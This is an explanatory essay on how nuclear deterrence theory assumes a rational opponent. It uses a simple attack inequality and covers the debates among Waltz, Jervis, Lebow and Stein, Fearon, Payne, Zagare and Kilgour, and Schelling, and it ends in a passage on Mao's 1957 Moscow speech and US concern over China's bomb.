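# The rational-adversary assumption in nuclear deterrence theory

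## What deterrence assumes about an opponent

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a nuclear response whose damage would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Governments had nuclear weapons before they had a theory of deterrence. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. During those years and the following decade, analysts worked out what might keep two nuclear-armed states from destroying each other. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as an Air Force project. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Many people credit deterrence for that, though Chatham House, the London policy institute, allows that the world may simply have been lucky.

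A deterrent threat can work only by influencing an opponent's decision. The usual account assumes that the opponent weighs consequences, wants to survive, and values its aims less than what it would lose in retaliation. Strategists and politicians tend to call an opponent with all three traits "rational" and to conclude that one who seems to lack any of them cannot be deterred. Scholars have long disputed how many of these traits deterrence requires.

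Deterrence by denial convinces an opponent that an attack would fail, for instance because missile defences would stop it. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment. Quackenbush (2010) writes in *Deterrence theory* that the deterring state must persuade a potential attacker that it has an effective military capability, that it could impose unacceptable costs, and that it would carry out the threat.

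The threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to make credible, because once the attacker's missiles have landed, retaliation saves nobody and may bring on more of them. In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that nations have bluffed, and have also made threats sincerely and changed their minds when the moment came. An attacker may well think retaliation unlikely. Proponents of nuclear punishment argue that the threat can still deter, because the harm would be so large.

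### The attack condition

A short inequality captures the reasoning. An actor attacks if

G − pC > S

where G is the gain it expects from attacking, p the chance, as the actor perceives it, that the other side will retaliate, C the cost of that retaliation to the actor, and S the value to the actor of leaving things as they are. All the quantities are in the actor's own units. A million deaths enter the sum only through how much the actor minds them. The inequality is crude, since it lets the attacker keep the gain even when retaliation comes and treats retaliation as a single yes-or-no event, but it has the right parts.

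U.S. Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, describes the same parts in words. According to its *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006), an adversary weighs the benefits of an action, its costs, and the "consequences of restraint", meaning the costs and benefits of not acting. Planners can therefore deny benefits (lower G), impose costs (raise pC) or encourage restraint (raise S).

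Suppose an actor would gain G = 10 from attacking, would lose C = 1,000 if the other side retaliated, puts the probability of retaliation at p = 0.02, and values not attacking at S = 0. The expected loss from retaliation is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so attacking is worth 10 − 20 = −10. This is less than S, so the actor does not attack. Any p above 0.01 would be enough to deter it. If retaliation would bring a loss of only 100, as a limited conventional response might, p would have to be above 0.1. This reasoning supports the view, which Quackenbush attributes to one school of theorists, that the mere possibility of retaliation is enough for deterrence between nuclear powers.

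Now change one term at a time.

| Actor | G | p | C | S | G − pC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0 | −10 | Holds back |
| Cares little for survival | 10 | 0.02 | 100 | 0 | 8 | Attacks |
| Misjudges the threat | 10 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | Attacks |
| Expects to lose power anyway | 10 | 0.02 | 1,000 | −15 | −10 | Attacks |
| Has unlimited aims | 5,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0 | 4,980 | Attacks |

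The actor who cares little for survival would suffer the same damage from retaliation as the baseline actor but minds it a tenth as much. It attacks, but a retaliatory threat that it thought more than 10% likely would stop it, and a threat against something it does care about might too. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, that to exploit a power to hurt, one needs to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him".

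An actor who values survival as much as anyone can still misjudge a threat. In Jablonsky's *Strategic Rationality Is Not Enough* (1991), a US Army War College study of Nazi decision-making, Hitler's early gambles look more like judgements about the threat than recklessness. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, Hitler's generals wanted to pull back because of France's military capabilities. Hitler, who later admitted that Germany then had no army worth mentioning, concluded that France lacked the will to respond. He argued that there was hardly any danger, never that the prize justified it, and in 1936 he was right. In August 1939 he made the same judgement about the British and French guarantee to Poland ("The men of Munich will not take the risk") and was wrong.

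A more ordinary tendency can lead to the same error. Chatham House notes that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible. An actor who rounds a probability of 0.02 down to zero sees a gain of 10 with no risk. This is a particular worry for deterrence that relies on small chances of enormous harm.

In the fourth row nothing about the attack has changed. It is still a bad bet, worth −10, but sitting still is worth −15. Chatham House gives the example of an isolated leadership, such as North Korea's, to whom using nuclear weapons might seem better than losing power. Jablonsky finds something similar in Hitler's decision to invade the Soviet Union in 1941: Hitler believed that Soviet strength was growing and that time was on Stalin's side, so that the cost of not attacking came to look unacceptable. (Real cases rarely change one term at a time. Hitler also had long-standing aims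 of conquest in the East and terrible intelligence, and said later that he would not have attacked had he known the size of the Soviet forces.)

Raising the expected punishment would also deter this actor, since the attack is worth −20 if p rises to 0.03. But the deterring state can also make peace more bearable. If S rises from −15 to −5, the original threat is enough to deter the actor again. Schelling insisted that a threat needs a matching assurance, perhaps an implicit one, that the opponent will not be punished if it complies. A government that threatens its opponent while seeming set on overthrowing it raises pC but also lowers S, and may end up no safer.

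Unlimited aims are the hard case for deterrence by punishment. With G at 5,000, attacking has a net gain of 4,000 even if retaliation is certain. Denial can still help, because an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success has an expected gain of only 5, which the baseline threat outweighs. Ambition alone does not put an actor in this row. A ruler who wants to govern the world needs to stay alive and keep a functioning state, so a bigger G comes with a bigger C. The only exception is an actor who thinks that the attack itself achieves the goal, or that others will complete the work after its death.

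### Stopping an act and forcing one

Deterrence, as discussed so far, concerns an opponent who has not yet acted. Schelling distinguished it from compellence, a word that seems to originate in *Arms and Influence*, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017). War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a US Army War College discussion, describes deterrence as using a threat to prevent an enemy from doing something. Compellence uses threats to make the enemy do something it does not want to do, or stop something it has already started.

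Compellence is generally harder than deterrence, and the inequality helps show why. Suppose the actor has already seized its prize and the other side demands it back. Giving in now means losing the 10 and being seen to lose it, so the actor might rate that outcome at −5. It will hold on as long as 10 − pC is greater than −5, so the threat must carry an expected cost above 15 to make it give in, whereas 10 would have been enough to prevent the seizure.

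Successful coercion is also easier to see than successful deterrence. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that a state that backs down under coercion does so in public. When deterrence succeeds, the opponent does not attack, but that is also what happens when the opponent never meant to attack. Any claim that a threat deterred an opponent therefore depends on evidence about what that opponent wanted.

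### Five assumptions in one word

Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "rationality is a collection of attributes" and that people can depart from it in many directions. He did not always distinguish these directions himself. *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen* (Campbell-Seremetis 2020), a dissertation on leaders whom others regard as irrational, finds that he slides between emotional decision-making, erratic behaviour, insurmountable tolerance of costs and insatiable aggression. These traits affect the inequality differently. Great tolerance of costs means a small C, insatiable aggression means a large G, and for an erratic actor nobody can assign steady values to either.

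Someone who says that deterrence works on rational opponents may be assuming any or all of the following:

- The opponent has consistent preferences. It can rank outcomes without going round in a circle, and it picks the option that it expects to lead to the outcome it ranks higher.
- It values something that the deterring state can threaten, such as its own life, its regime, its population or its army.
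- Its aims are limited, in the sense that achieving them is worth only a bounded cost to it.
- It perceives the situation accurately, or at least accurately enough to know what will bring retaliation, how likely that is and how bad it would be.
- It controls its own forces, so that its weapons go off when it decides they should and otherwise stay put.

Rationality in the economist's sense requires only consistent preferences. Political scientists call this instrumental rationality, which means choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. An actor that prefers surrender to war, war to humiliation, and humiliation to surrender fails this test. No set of numbers can represent its preferences, so the inequality cannot be applied to it. The test is otherwise easy to pass. Zagare (2013) argues in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now* that an actor who purposefully pursues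 its goals is rational even if those goals are wrong-headed, emotionally driven, based on misinformation or disastrous.

Zagare, a game theorist, concedes that the definition is circular but thinks it useful. Quackenbush considers it immensely difficult, if not impossible, to show that an action was irrational, because one would have to prove that the actor deliberately chose against its own preferences, given the situation as it saw it. Theorists therefore assume rationality instead of testing for it. Very little follows from such an undemanding assumption. A planner who knows that an opponent is instrumentally rational still does not know the size of its G or its C.

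Whether an opponent has limited aims and values something the other side can threaten depends on what it wants, so an opponent indifferent to its own death is not making an error of logic. Not everyone separates rationality from goals in this way. Jablonsky reports an exchange between two philosophers over whether Satan is rational. Abraham Kaplan held that rationality includes judging which values are worth pursuing, so Satan is a fool from beginning to end. Felix Oppenheim answered that if Satan has a fine mind he is no fool, however diabolic his goals, and that this is what makes him dangerous. Jablonsky sides with Oppenheim's narrower definition and treats the moral verdict as a separate matter. This seems right for deterrence, because calling an opponent's goals mad does not show whether a given threat would outweigh them.

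A deterring state is partly responsible for how its opponent perceives the situation, and either side can misjudge the other. In 1973 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, went to war with Israel willing to risk military defeat, because even a losing war could improve his political position. Egypt was defeated, and his position did improve. According to Jablonsky, most Israelis saw no point in a war that Egypt could not win, and so did not expect one. Sadat's calculation was sound, but the Israelis had misjudged what he stood to gain.

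The inequality leaves out control over one's forces because it describes a single decision-maker, whereas a government is made up of many people. Schelling's list of things that can look like irrationality includes collective decisions by individuals who have different values and do not act as a single entity, and Strategic Command tells its planners to deter "multiple decision-makers at multiple levels". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy dropped depth charges on Soviet submarines without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear weapons. Even if both national leaders had reasoned flawlessly, a frightened submarine crew could have started a war.

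The list deliberately leaves out S. An actor can meet all five assumptions and still attack if it finds the status quo bad enough. That reflects the actor's situation, which the deterring state may have helped to create.

### Crazy, irrational and mad

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli professor of public policy, used the term "crazy states" for opponents unlike those deterrence theory usually assumes. In *Crazy states* (1971), he applied it to states with extreme goals and a high tolerance for risk, with Nazi Germany as his main example. *When Craziness Makes Sense* (2017), an op-ed from the Jewish People Policy Institute, of which Dror was founding president, gives four marks of a crazy state: it pursues aggressive goals against others, is radically committed to them, is ready to flout international standards and act immorally, and has the deadly capabilities to match.

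Dror's crazy state must be able to plan, learn from its mistakes and find better ways to reach its ends. Clifton and Lustick (2026) stress this point in *Israel Justified Its Wars by Calling Enemies “Crazy”*, even though they are hostile to Dror's book. Such a state therefore passes the economist's test of rationality. It calculates consistently, but from extreme preferences, meaning goals or tolerances far from the usual. In the inequality, these preferences appear as a very large G, a small C, or both.

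Clifton and Lustick read Dror as arguing for pre-emption and destruction instead of deterrence against crazy states. The institute's op-ed does call for overwhelming force in some cases, but it also asks for red lines that are "unfailingly enforced". Since reliable enforcement is a way of making threats more credible, Dror's admirers still expect a crazy state to notice them.

The label "crazy" is open to dispute because its criteria call for moral and political judgements rather than measurements. The op-ed applies it to Iran, Syria, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Islamic State. Clifton and Lustick, in an extract from a polemical book against Israeli policy and its American backers, use much the same criteria and conclude that Israel meets them. A state might meet several of these criteria and still value its own survival above anything it could gain from a nuclear attack.

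The terms of Louis René Beres (2020), in *Complex Determinations*, are tighter. Beres, a professor of international law, calls a state rational if it values its own survival above every other preference or combination of preferences. An irrational state would accept a significant risk of annihilation for the sake of something it ranks higher, such as a religious obligation or a national destiny. A mad one has no consistent ordering of preferences at all. (He does not hold to this everywhere: a footnote to the same essay counts disorderly values and errors of calculation as forms of irrationality.)

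An economist would thus call Beres's irrational state rational, and his mad state is nearly the reverse of Dror's crazy one. Daniel Ellsberg, an early nuclear strategist, also distinguished two kinds of madness, but he did so to ask what a leader might gain by feigning them.

"Irrational does not mean 'crazy'", wrote Beres and Chain (2012) in *Israel and Iran at the eleventh hour*. Chain is a former head of the US Strategic Air Command. The difference matters in practice because a threat can deter a leadership only by endangering something it values. An irrational leadership may still have a rank order of preferences, and a state that can discover this order can threaten whatever is at the top. This is difficult, because a planner would have to learn what a foreign leadership privately ranks above its country's survival, find a way to endanger it, and make the threat believable.

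A mad state in Beres's sense cannot be deterred, because no threat would change its behaviour in a predictable direction. Without stable preferences, its leadership probably also could not sustain the years of spending, secrecy and engineering needed to build a nuclear arsenal. The more likely danger is a mad leader who inherits the weapons, or one who goes mad after they are built.

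## How much rationality theorists say deterrence needs

Theorists generally agree that threats are useless against a leadership with no stable preferences, but they disagree about other leaderships. Some think that any ruler who can grasp what a nuclear weapon does is rational enough for deterrence to work. Others think that ordinary, intelligent leaders are regularly less rational than deterrence requires.

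### Waltz's low bar

Among these theorists, Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, thought deterrence needed the least rationality. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely, partly because they make a government's calculations much easier. Before a conventional war, a government has to estimate the strength of armies, the loyalty of allies and the endurance of the enemy. It often gets these wrong, and it may go ahead anyway because defeat would be distant and limited. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory while believing that their forces were about equal. Japan's plan in 1941 depended on Germany defeating the Soviet Union and on the Americans tiring of the war within a year or two.

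A government thinking of attacking a nuclear state only has to judge whether some warheads might get through. It hardly matters whether the government would lose two cities or ten. In the attack condition, a leader can underestimate p by a large factor and still hold back if C is large enough.

Retaliation might well be pointless by the time it came, but Waltz thought an attacker could not rely on its victim to see it that way. He liked the approach of Bernard Brodie, an early nuclear strategist, who asked how governments behave when facing awesome dangers and answered "very carefully". In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee destroying them all. By Waltz's argument, the 10% that might survive would be enough to deter an attack.

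Waltz concluded that nuclear peace depends on rulers' "aversion to running catastrophic risks", whether or not they are rational. In 1981 Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya were the favourite examples of rulers who should not be trusted with a bomb. Waltz pointed out that Amin stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed British troops might come. When Egypt and Libya raided each other in July 1977, Qaddafi kept the fighting limited and accepted mediation, even after two large Egyptian air strikes on one of his bases.

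He thus requires rulers to grasp only one very large fact and to be only a little consistent. But he still assumes that a ruler values something a nuclear weapon would destroy. "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule," he wrote. Amin and Qaddafi support this assumption, since both backed off when their own power was at risk.

Hitler is a harder case. Waltz thought the prospect of immediate mass death in Germany would almost surely have stopped him. But in *Sagan Responds* (2010), the political scientist Scott Sagan, Waltz's long-standing opponent on the spread of nuclear weapons, described Hitler as a leader who did not fear the consequences of war. For the 1930s the evidence favours Waltz, since Hitler was gambling that Britain and France would not fight.

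By 1945, as Sagan noted, Hitler thought that the German people deserved destruction. Waltz conceded that Hitler would probably have fired nuclear weapons then if he had had them. But he argued that subordinates might have refused, as they apparently did when Hitler ordered gas warfare early that year, and that no country would push a nuclear-armed enemy to decisive defeat. Waltz's argument therefore requires very little rationality from a cornered leader, but only because it assumes that the leader's subordinates and enemies will act sensibly.

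Sagan's main objection concerns control over the weapons. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of his debate with Waltz, Sagan stresses that nuclear weapons are in the hands of "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations". He expects the biases of professional military organisations to lead to deliberate or accidental nuclear war, whatever the ruler wants. Waltz replied that new nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons, that small arsenals are easy to hide and guard, and that generals dislike uncertainty. Even if all of that is true, an organisation with a strong incentive to avoid accidents can still have them.

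### Leaders who misjudge and leaders who feel cornered

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, started from the fact that a threat's effect depends on how the opponent perceives it. His *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) collects examples that show how many things the deterring state can get wrong. Early in the twentieth century, President Theodore Roosevelt warned the two factions in a Cuban conflict that he would have to send troops if they raided American property. Each faction believed that American intervention would help it, so both began harassing Americans.

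In 1941 Japan's leaders had no doubt that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, so a more convincing American promise to fight would have made no difference. Many of them expected a limited war, followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. They needed to be convinced that the Americans would go on fighting for years. In the 1960s American officials took great care to make their threats against North Vietnam credible, but North Vietnam's leaders preferred the punishment to giving up reunification.

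Misperception can also help the deterring state. In the 1930s British officials overestimated the damage per ton of German bombs by a factor of 25. They also believed that Germany had built its air force to destroy British cities, when Germany had built it mainly to support ground troops. Britain was frightened of an attack that Germany had neither planned nor equipped itself to make, which Jervis calls self-deterrence. So a threat can succeed without accurate perception, although the state making it then has little idea why it works.

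Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made a broader case against deterrence, drawing mostly on crises in which it had failed. Deterrence theorists tend to assume that an aggressor is looking for opportunities and that a firm commitment will discourage it. In Lebow and Stein's cases, leaders more often acted from need, because their position at home or abroad was getting worse and they felt they could not wait.

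Egypt, for example, had lost the Sinai Peninsula to Israel in 1967. Its leaders could neither accept the loss nor mount the military effort to reverse it. In 1969 they began a war of attrition along the Suez Canal, expecting to wear Israel down by killing enough of its soldiers. They persuaded themselves that Israel would not escalate in return, but it bombed targets deep inside Egypt. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann call this pattern defensive avoidance. People who can find no good option settle on the least bad one, then play down its dangers and ignore warnings. By then, making a threat clearer or more emphatic may not deter them.

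It may even do harm. In the summer of 1941 the United States and other Western powers froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, hoping to restrain it. Japan's leaders concluded that they would soon be at their enemies' mercy and should fight while they could. In the notation of the previous section, the embargo lowered S.

*Rational Deterrence Theory* (Lebow and Stein 1989) attributes four assumptions to deterrence theorists: that would-be attackers are instrumentally rational, that they take risks for gain, that domestic politics does not constrain them, and that they can tell whether they are the challenger or the defender. It concludes by dismissing such theories as being about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". But only the first assumption concerns rationality in the economist's sense. Sadat's decision to go to war in 1973 fits that assumption but violates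 the second and third, because he was responding to domestic pressure and a status quo he found intolerable.

Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, challenges the economist's assumption. Most people prefer a certain gain of 100 to an even chance of 200 or nothing, but prefer to gamble when the same sums are losses. A leader's choice may therefore depend on whether he sees the present situation as normal or as a loss to be recovered, even when every payoff is the same. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* rebuilds three standard deterrence games on this basis and gives a reason why cornered leaders might take bad bets even without wishful thinking.

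Most of these cases are conventional wars, in which Waltz would expect such errors. The 1973 war is a partial exception, because Egypt could not be sure that Israel had no nuclear weapons. Waltz thought that a nuclear threat protects a state's own territory but does little to protect disputed land, since nobody would expect Israel to commit national suicide over the Sinai. His answer is fair, but it means that a frightened and rational opponent can still start a large war against a nuclear state.

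### The trouble with studying failures

Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, objected to how critics had used case studies, which they valued as a source of ideas but considered "so biased as to be useless" as tests of the theory. Suppose that 100 hostile governments consider attacking and 90 decide against it. A scholar who studies the 10 that attack may find wishful thinking in 8 of them, but deterrence has still worked nine times out of ten. The scholar also cannot say that wishful thinking caused the attacks without knowing how common it was among the other 90, whose decisions left no crisis to study.

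Large statistical samples have the opposite fault, because they include many pairs of countries with no wish to fight. Achen and Snidal give a hypothetical example in which sharing a superpower ally seems to cut the risk of war between two countries by ten percentage points. If half the pairs in the sample were never hostile, the true effect among the rest is twenty points.

Achen and Snidal held that a theory of rational deterrence does not require leaders to calculate, as long as their behaviour fits the axioms of rational choice, though they disagreed with each other about whether leaders often do calculate. Lebow and Stein thought this made the theory too easy to defend, since a scholar can always explain a strange decision afterwards by adding a motive. In May 1967 Egypt's war minister estimated that his forces could handle an intervention by the US Sixth Fleet. Lebow and Stein asked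 whether Achen and Snidal would count this as evidence against the theory or exclude it from the theory's scope as a kind of pathology.

Scholars disagree even about whether deterrence worked in particular crises. They have classified the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held and China shelled, as a success for deterrence, as a failure, and as not acute enough to count. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* by Fearon (2002) describes a much larger disagreement. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another country from attack, and they judged that the threat worked in 34 of them. Lebow and Stein reviewed the same data and accepted only 10 cases as genuine tests of deterrence, with at most 2 successes.

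Fearon thinks rational behaviour could produce this gap. A government that expects strong resistance will start a crisis only if it wants the prize badly enough to accept the risk, so easily frightened governments have stayed out by the time the defender issues its threat. Even a believable threat may then fail, because the challenger allowed for it before starting. Threats work better on opportunists who did not expect anyone to object.

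In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia was about as likely to fight as to stay out, and he backed Austria against Serbia anyway. He did not back down even after Russia's mobilisation convinced him it meant to fight. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela and had assumed the United States would not mind. Roosevelt concentrated his fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany agreed to arbitration, though it had little reason to think he would really go to war.

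By discarding the cases with weak threats, Lebow and Stein kept the ones with the most determined challengers. Deterrence would therefore have a low success rate in their sample whether leaders deceive themselves or know exactly what they are risking. Fearon's argument does not support the older theory either, since he thinks it overlooked how states choose their crises. To tell a self-deceiving leader from a determined one, historians have to find out what each leader expected before the crisis began.

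### Threats fitted to the opponent

Keith Payne, a strategist who served in the Pentagon under George W. Bush, turned similar worries about foreign leaders' values into a policy. His book *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001) distinguishes leaders who are instrumentally rational from those whom American officials would also find reasonable, because they share the officials' ideas about which ends are worth dying for. Payne argued that Cold War planners had assumed their opponents were both, and so had thought they could deter them by threatening a fixed amount of damage. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, put that amount at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and at least half of Soviet industry.

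Payne still assumes that opponents have consistent preferences, but he denies that a deterring state can take for granted what they value or how far their aims go. His remedy is tailored deterrence, a phrase the Pentagon adopted in its 2006 defence review. Planners are supposed to find out who makes the opponent's decisions, what those people value and fear, how they rate American resolve, and what they expect to happen if they hold back. They then choose threats, forces and public messages to match. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review accordingly set out separate strategies for Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. For North Korea, the threat was that the regime would not survive if it used nuclear weapons.

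The United States had already tried something similar. Harold Brown, defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, argued that Soviet leaders valued the regime's sources of power as well as the lives of their people, so the United States should target the army, the internal security forces and the Communist Party. Jervis agreed with the principle but thought American planners had stopped analysing Soviet beliefs where it suited them. If Soviet leaders believed their own claims to popular support, they might expect the party to re-emerge after a war, just as Americans would expect democracy to. He also thought the new threat was no more credible than the old threat to destroy cities, since the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in reply to either.

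Waltz rejected such refinements. He called American estimates of the damage needed for deterrence "absurdly high" and thought the risk of losing two cities would stop almost anyone. The dispute is partly about how many leaders value something more than their country and their power over it. Payne thought there were enough such leaders to plan for. But a planner who misjudges what a secretive leadership values may threaten something it does not care about, whereas an ordinary nuclear threat endangers nearly everything a government could value.

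### A contradiction in the classical theory

Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour thought the theory had a logical fault, regardless of what real leaders are like. Theorists have often modelled a nuclear confrontation as the game of Chicken, in which each side can cooperate (leave things alone) or defect (attack, or fight back). The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with side A's ranking first.

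| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | Status quo (3, 3) | B wins (2, 4) |
| A defects | A wins (4, 2) | Conflict (1, 1) |

If A attacks, B gets 1 by fighting back and 2 by giving in, so a rational B gives in. A can foresee this, and since winning is worth 4 to A and the status quo only 3, a rational A attacks. Peace is therefore not an equilibrium in this game, meaning an outcome that neither side could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Yet the nuclear powers have kept the peace for decades. *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a short introduction to Zagare and Kilgour's approach, concludes that classical theorists can explain this only by assuming that the same states are rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

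Zagare and Kilgour count a threat in their model only if the state making it would want to carry it out. Zagare (2023) traces the name "perfect deterrence" to the economist Reinhard Selten, who had made this a condition of rational strategy in 1975. To meet the condition, Zagare and Kilgour drop the assumption that conflict is always the worst outcome. If B would rather fight than give in, with conflict worth 2 to B and surrender worth 1, it is rational for B to fight. It is then rational for A to leave things alone, because A prefers the status quo to conflict.

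On this view, deterrence reaches only as far as a state's real willingness to fight. It is easier to believe that a government would fight rather than lose its own country than that it would accept nuclear destruction over a distant ally. Defenders of the older view can answer that B need not be irrational, since A only has to suspect that B might be. Waltz wrote that no state can "bet heavily on another state's rationality". Zagare and Kilgour also allow for doubt, but in their models A is unsure of B's preferences rather than its rationality. The attacker weighs a chance of retaliation either way, so the two theories often agree about whether to attack. They differ over what a government should do to keep that chance high.

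### Anger as a source of credibility

Thomas Schelling's solution to the problem of retaliation was "the threat that leaves something to chance". He compared two nuclear states to mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where one of them might slip. The one who minds the danger more will give way first. The game theorist Robert Powell objected that only an accident or an irrational act could start the war, so if leaders are rational and keep control of their weapons, there is nothing to leave to chance.

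Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott accept that and argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that irrational acts are entirely possible. They point out that in 1962 an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled neither event, but each still had to decide how to respond. Pauly and McDermott write that chance can enter when a leader overreacts to an accident, loses his temper after a humiliation, or misreads the motives behind something that others did without orders. Because neither side can be sure how the other's leader will react to such a shock, a threat that nobody would calmly carry out can still be frightening.

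McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi had already given an evolutionary reason for taking this seriously in a 2017 article on revenge and deterrence. People who reliably hit back would have suffered fewer attacks, so natural selection favoured a desire for revenge even when it gains them nothing. A leader who had just lost a city might retaliate because he wanted revenge, and potential attackers would understand this because they feel the same desire. This would remove the contradiction that troubled Zagare and Kilgour, since the same person can dread war before an attack and want revenge after it.

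The argument is plausible about people, but one person's anger is weak evidence about a launch order, which passes through a staff and a chain of command. Anger is also hard to confine to the cases where it is useful. As Pauly and McDermott say, either side in a crisis may be carried away and do something it never planned. Anger that makes a leader's threat to retaliate believable also makes that leader more likely to escalate after a false alarm.

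### Which disagreements are real

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato reject the psychologists' account. In *How States Think* (2023) they call a state's decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from real deliberation. They find that most states meet this standard most of the time, including Japan when it attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany when it invaded the Soviet Union. The exceptions they identify include the American decisions to launch the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 and to invade Iraq in 2003.

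Mearsheimer and Rosato thus see Japan in 1941 as a model of rationality, while Lebow and Stein count it against deterrence. Both can be right, because a well-argued theory can be wrong and a desperate position can make war look like the better choice. Mearsheimer and Rosato's other main claim, that states almost always put their survival ahead of their other goals, matters more for nuclear deterrence.

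Many of these arguments conflate whether deterrence needs a given trait with whether leaders have it. The table separates the two questions.

| Assumption | Who thinks deterrence can do without it | Who thinks it often fails in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Waltz, given a fear of catastrophe | *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*; Pauly and McDermott, for leaders under stress |
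| Something to threaten | Nobody | Jervis and Payne think it exists but that deterring states misjudge it |
| Limited aims | Nobody | Payne, for some leaders |
| Accurate perception | Waltz, beyond the basic fact of what the weapons do | Jervis; Lebow and Stein |
| Control over one's own forces | Schelling, up to a point, since some risk of losing control adds to the threat | Sagan |

Waltz and Jervis disagree less about perception than their difference in tone suggests. Jervis shows that leaders misread each other badly, and Waltz says that leaders can do this and still avoid nuclear war.

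Waltz expects fear to restrain an opponent who feels cornered, while Lebow and Stein expect him to talk himself into taking the risk. The Cuban missile crisis offers some evidence for both views. In October 1961 American officials let Moscow know that they had discovered how weak its nuclear forces were, hoping to make Khrushchev more cautious. Lebow believes that this frightened him into sending missiles to Cuba the following year. Khrushchev withdrew them once war looked close, which fits Waltz's view.

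## Mao's China: remarks about surviving nuclear war and conduct in the 1969 crisis

In 1957 Mao Zedong, who led China from 1949 until his death in 1976, told an audience of Communists in Moscow that half of mankind could die in a nuclear war and the result would not be so bad. More than any other ruler of the period, he seemed to lack the fear that Waltz relied on.

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards, and by autumn Mao believed the Soviet Union was about to attack China with nuclear weapons. His behaviour in those months is better evidence of whether threats could deter him than his remarks in Moscow about surviving nuclear war.

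### The Moscow speech

In a speech to a conference of 68 Communist and workers' parties on 18 November 1957, Mao estimated that a future war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and thought even this too low if the bombs really fell (Mao 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). He called the prospect "very scary", but said that losing half would not be that bad, because "the other half will still remain, but imperialism will be destroyed completely". He predicted that the whole world would be socialist and that the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years. The English text is a translation of the Russian record of his interpreter's words, so the phrasing is only approximately his.

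People usually quote the remark without its context. Mao was talking about a war that the other side had started, and he explained why he would accept the losses: "Because we did not want it, and they are imposing a war on us." A few minutes earlier he had said he wanted fifteen years of peace. China then made about 5 million tons of steel a year and hoped to make 40 million by the end of that period. By then, he said, the Soviet Union would have overtaken the United States, China would have overtaken Britain, and nobody would dare to fight them.

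Taken literally, the speech suggests that Mao had a small C, meaning he would have minded the damage from a nuclear war less than most leaders. But it also suggests a high S, because Mao, unlike Hitler in 1941, expected to win by waiting. He therefore had little reason to start a war even if he did not fear one. The remark is more worrying for anyone hoping to coerce him, since a leader who does not fear nuclear war is hard to move by threatening one.

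Much of the speech was a pep talk. Mao complained that some people in the Communist camp still thought America strong because of its steel, planes and cannon. He cited the Chinese civil war, Korea, Vietnam and Suez to show that the side with less steel often wins. The obvious objection was that the Americans also had hydrogen bombs, while China, he admitted, had only grenades and a Soviet "elder brother" with a bomb. Mao answered that objection with his remark about the surviving half of mankind.

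### Kennedy's fears and the plans for an attack

Mao ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. By the time John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, American intelligence knew about the programme but little about its progress. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided what to do about the programme. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

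In the meetings that Burr and Richelson describe, Kennedy talked about Chinese power rather than Mao's state of mind. He thought China would be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s and that a Chinese bomb would endanger the US position in Asia. His officials worried that China's neighbours would move closer to it and that India or Japan would want their own bombs. But Kennedy and some of his advisers also assumed that the Soviet leaders took the dangers of nuclear escalation more seriously than the Chinese did.

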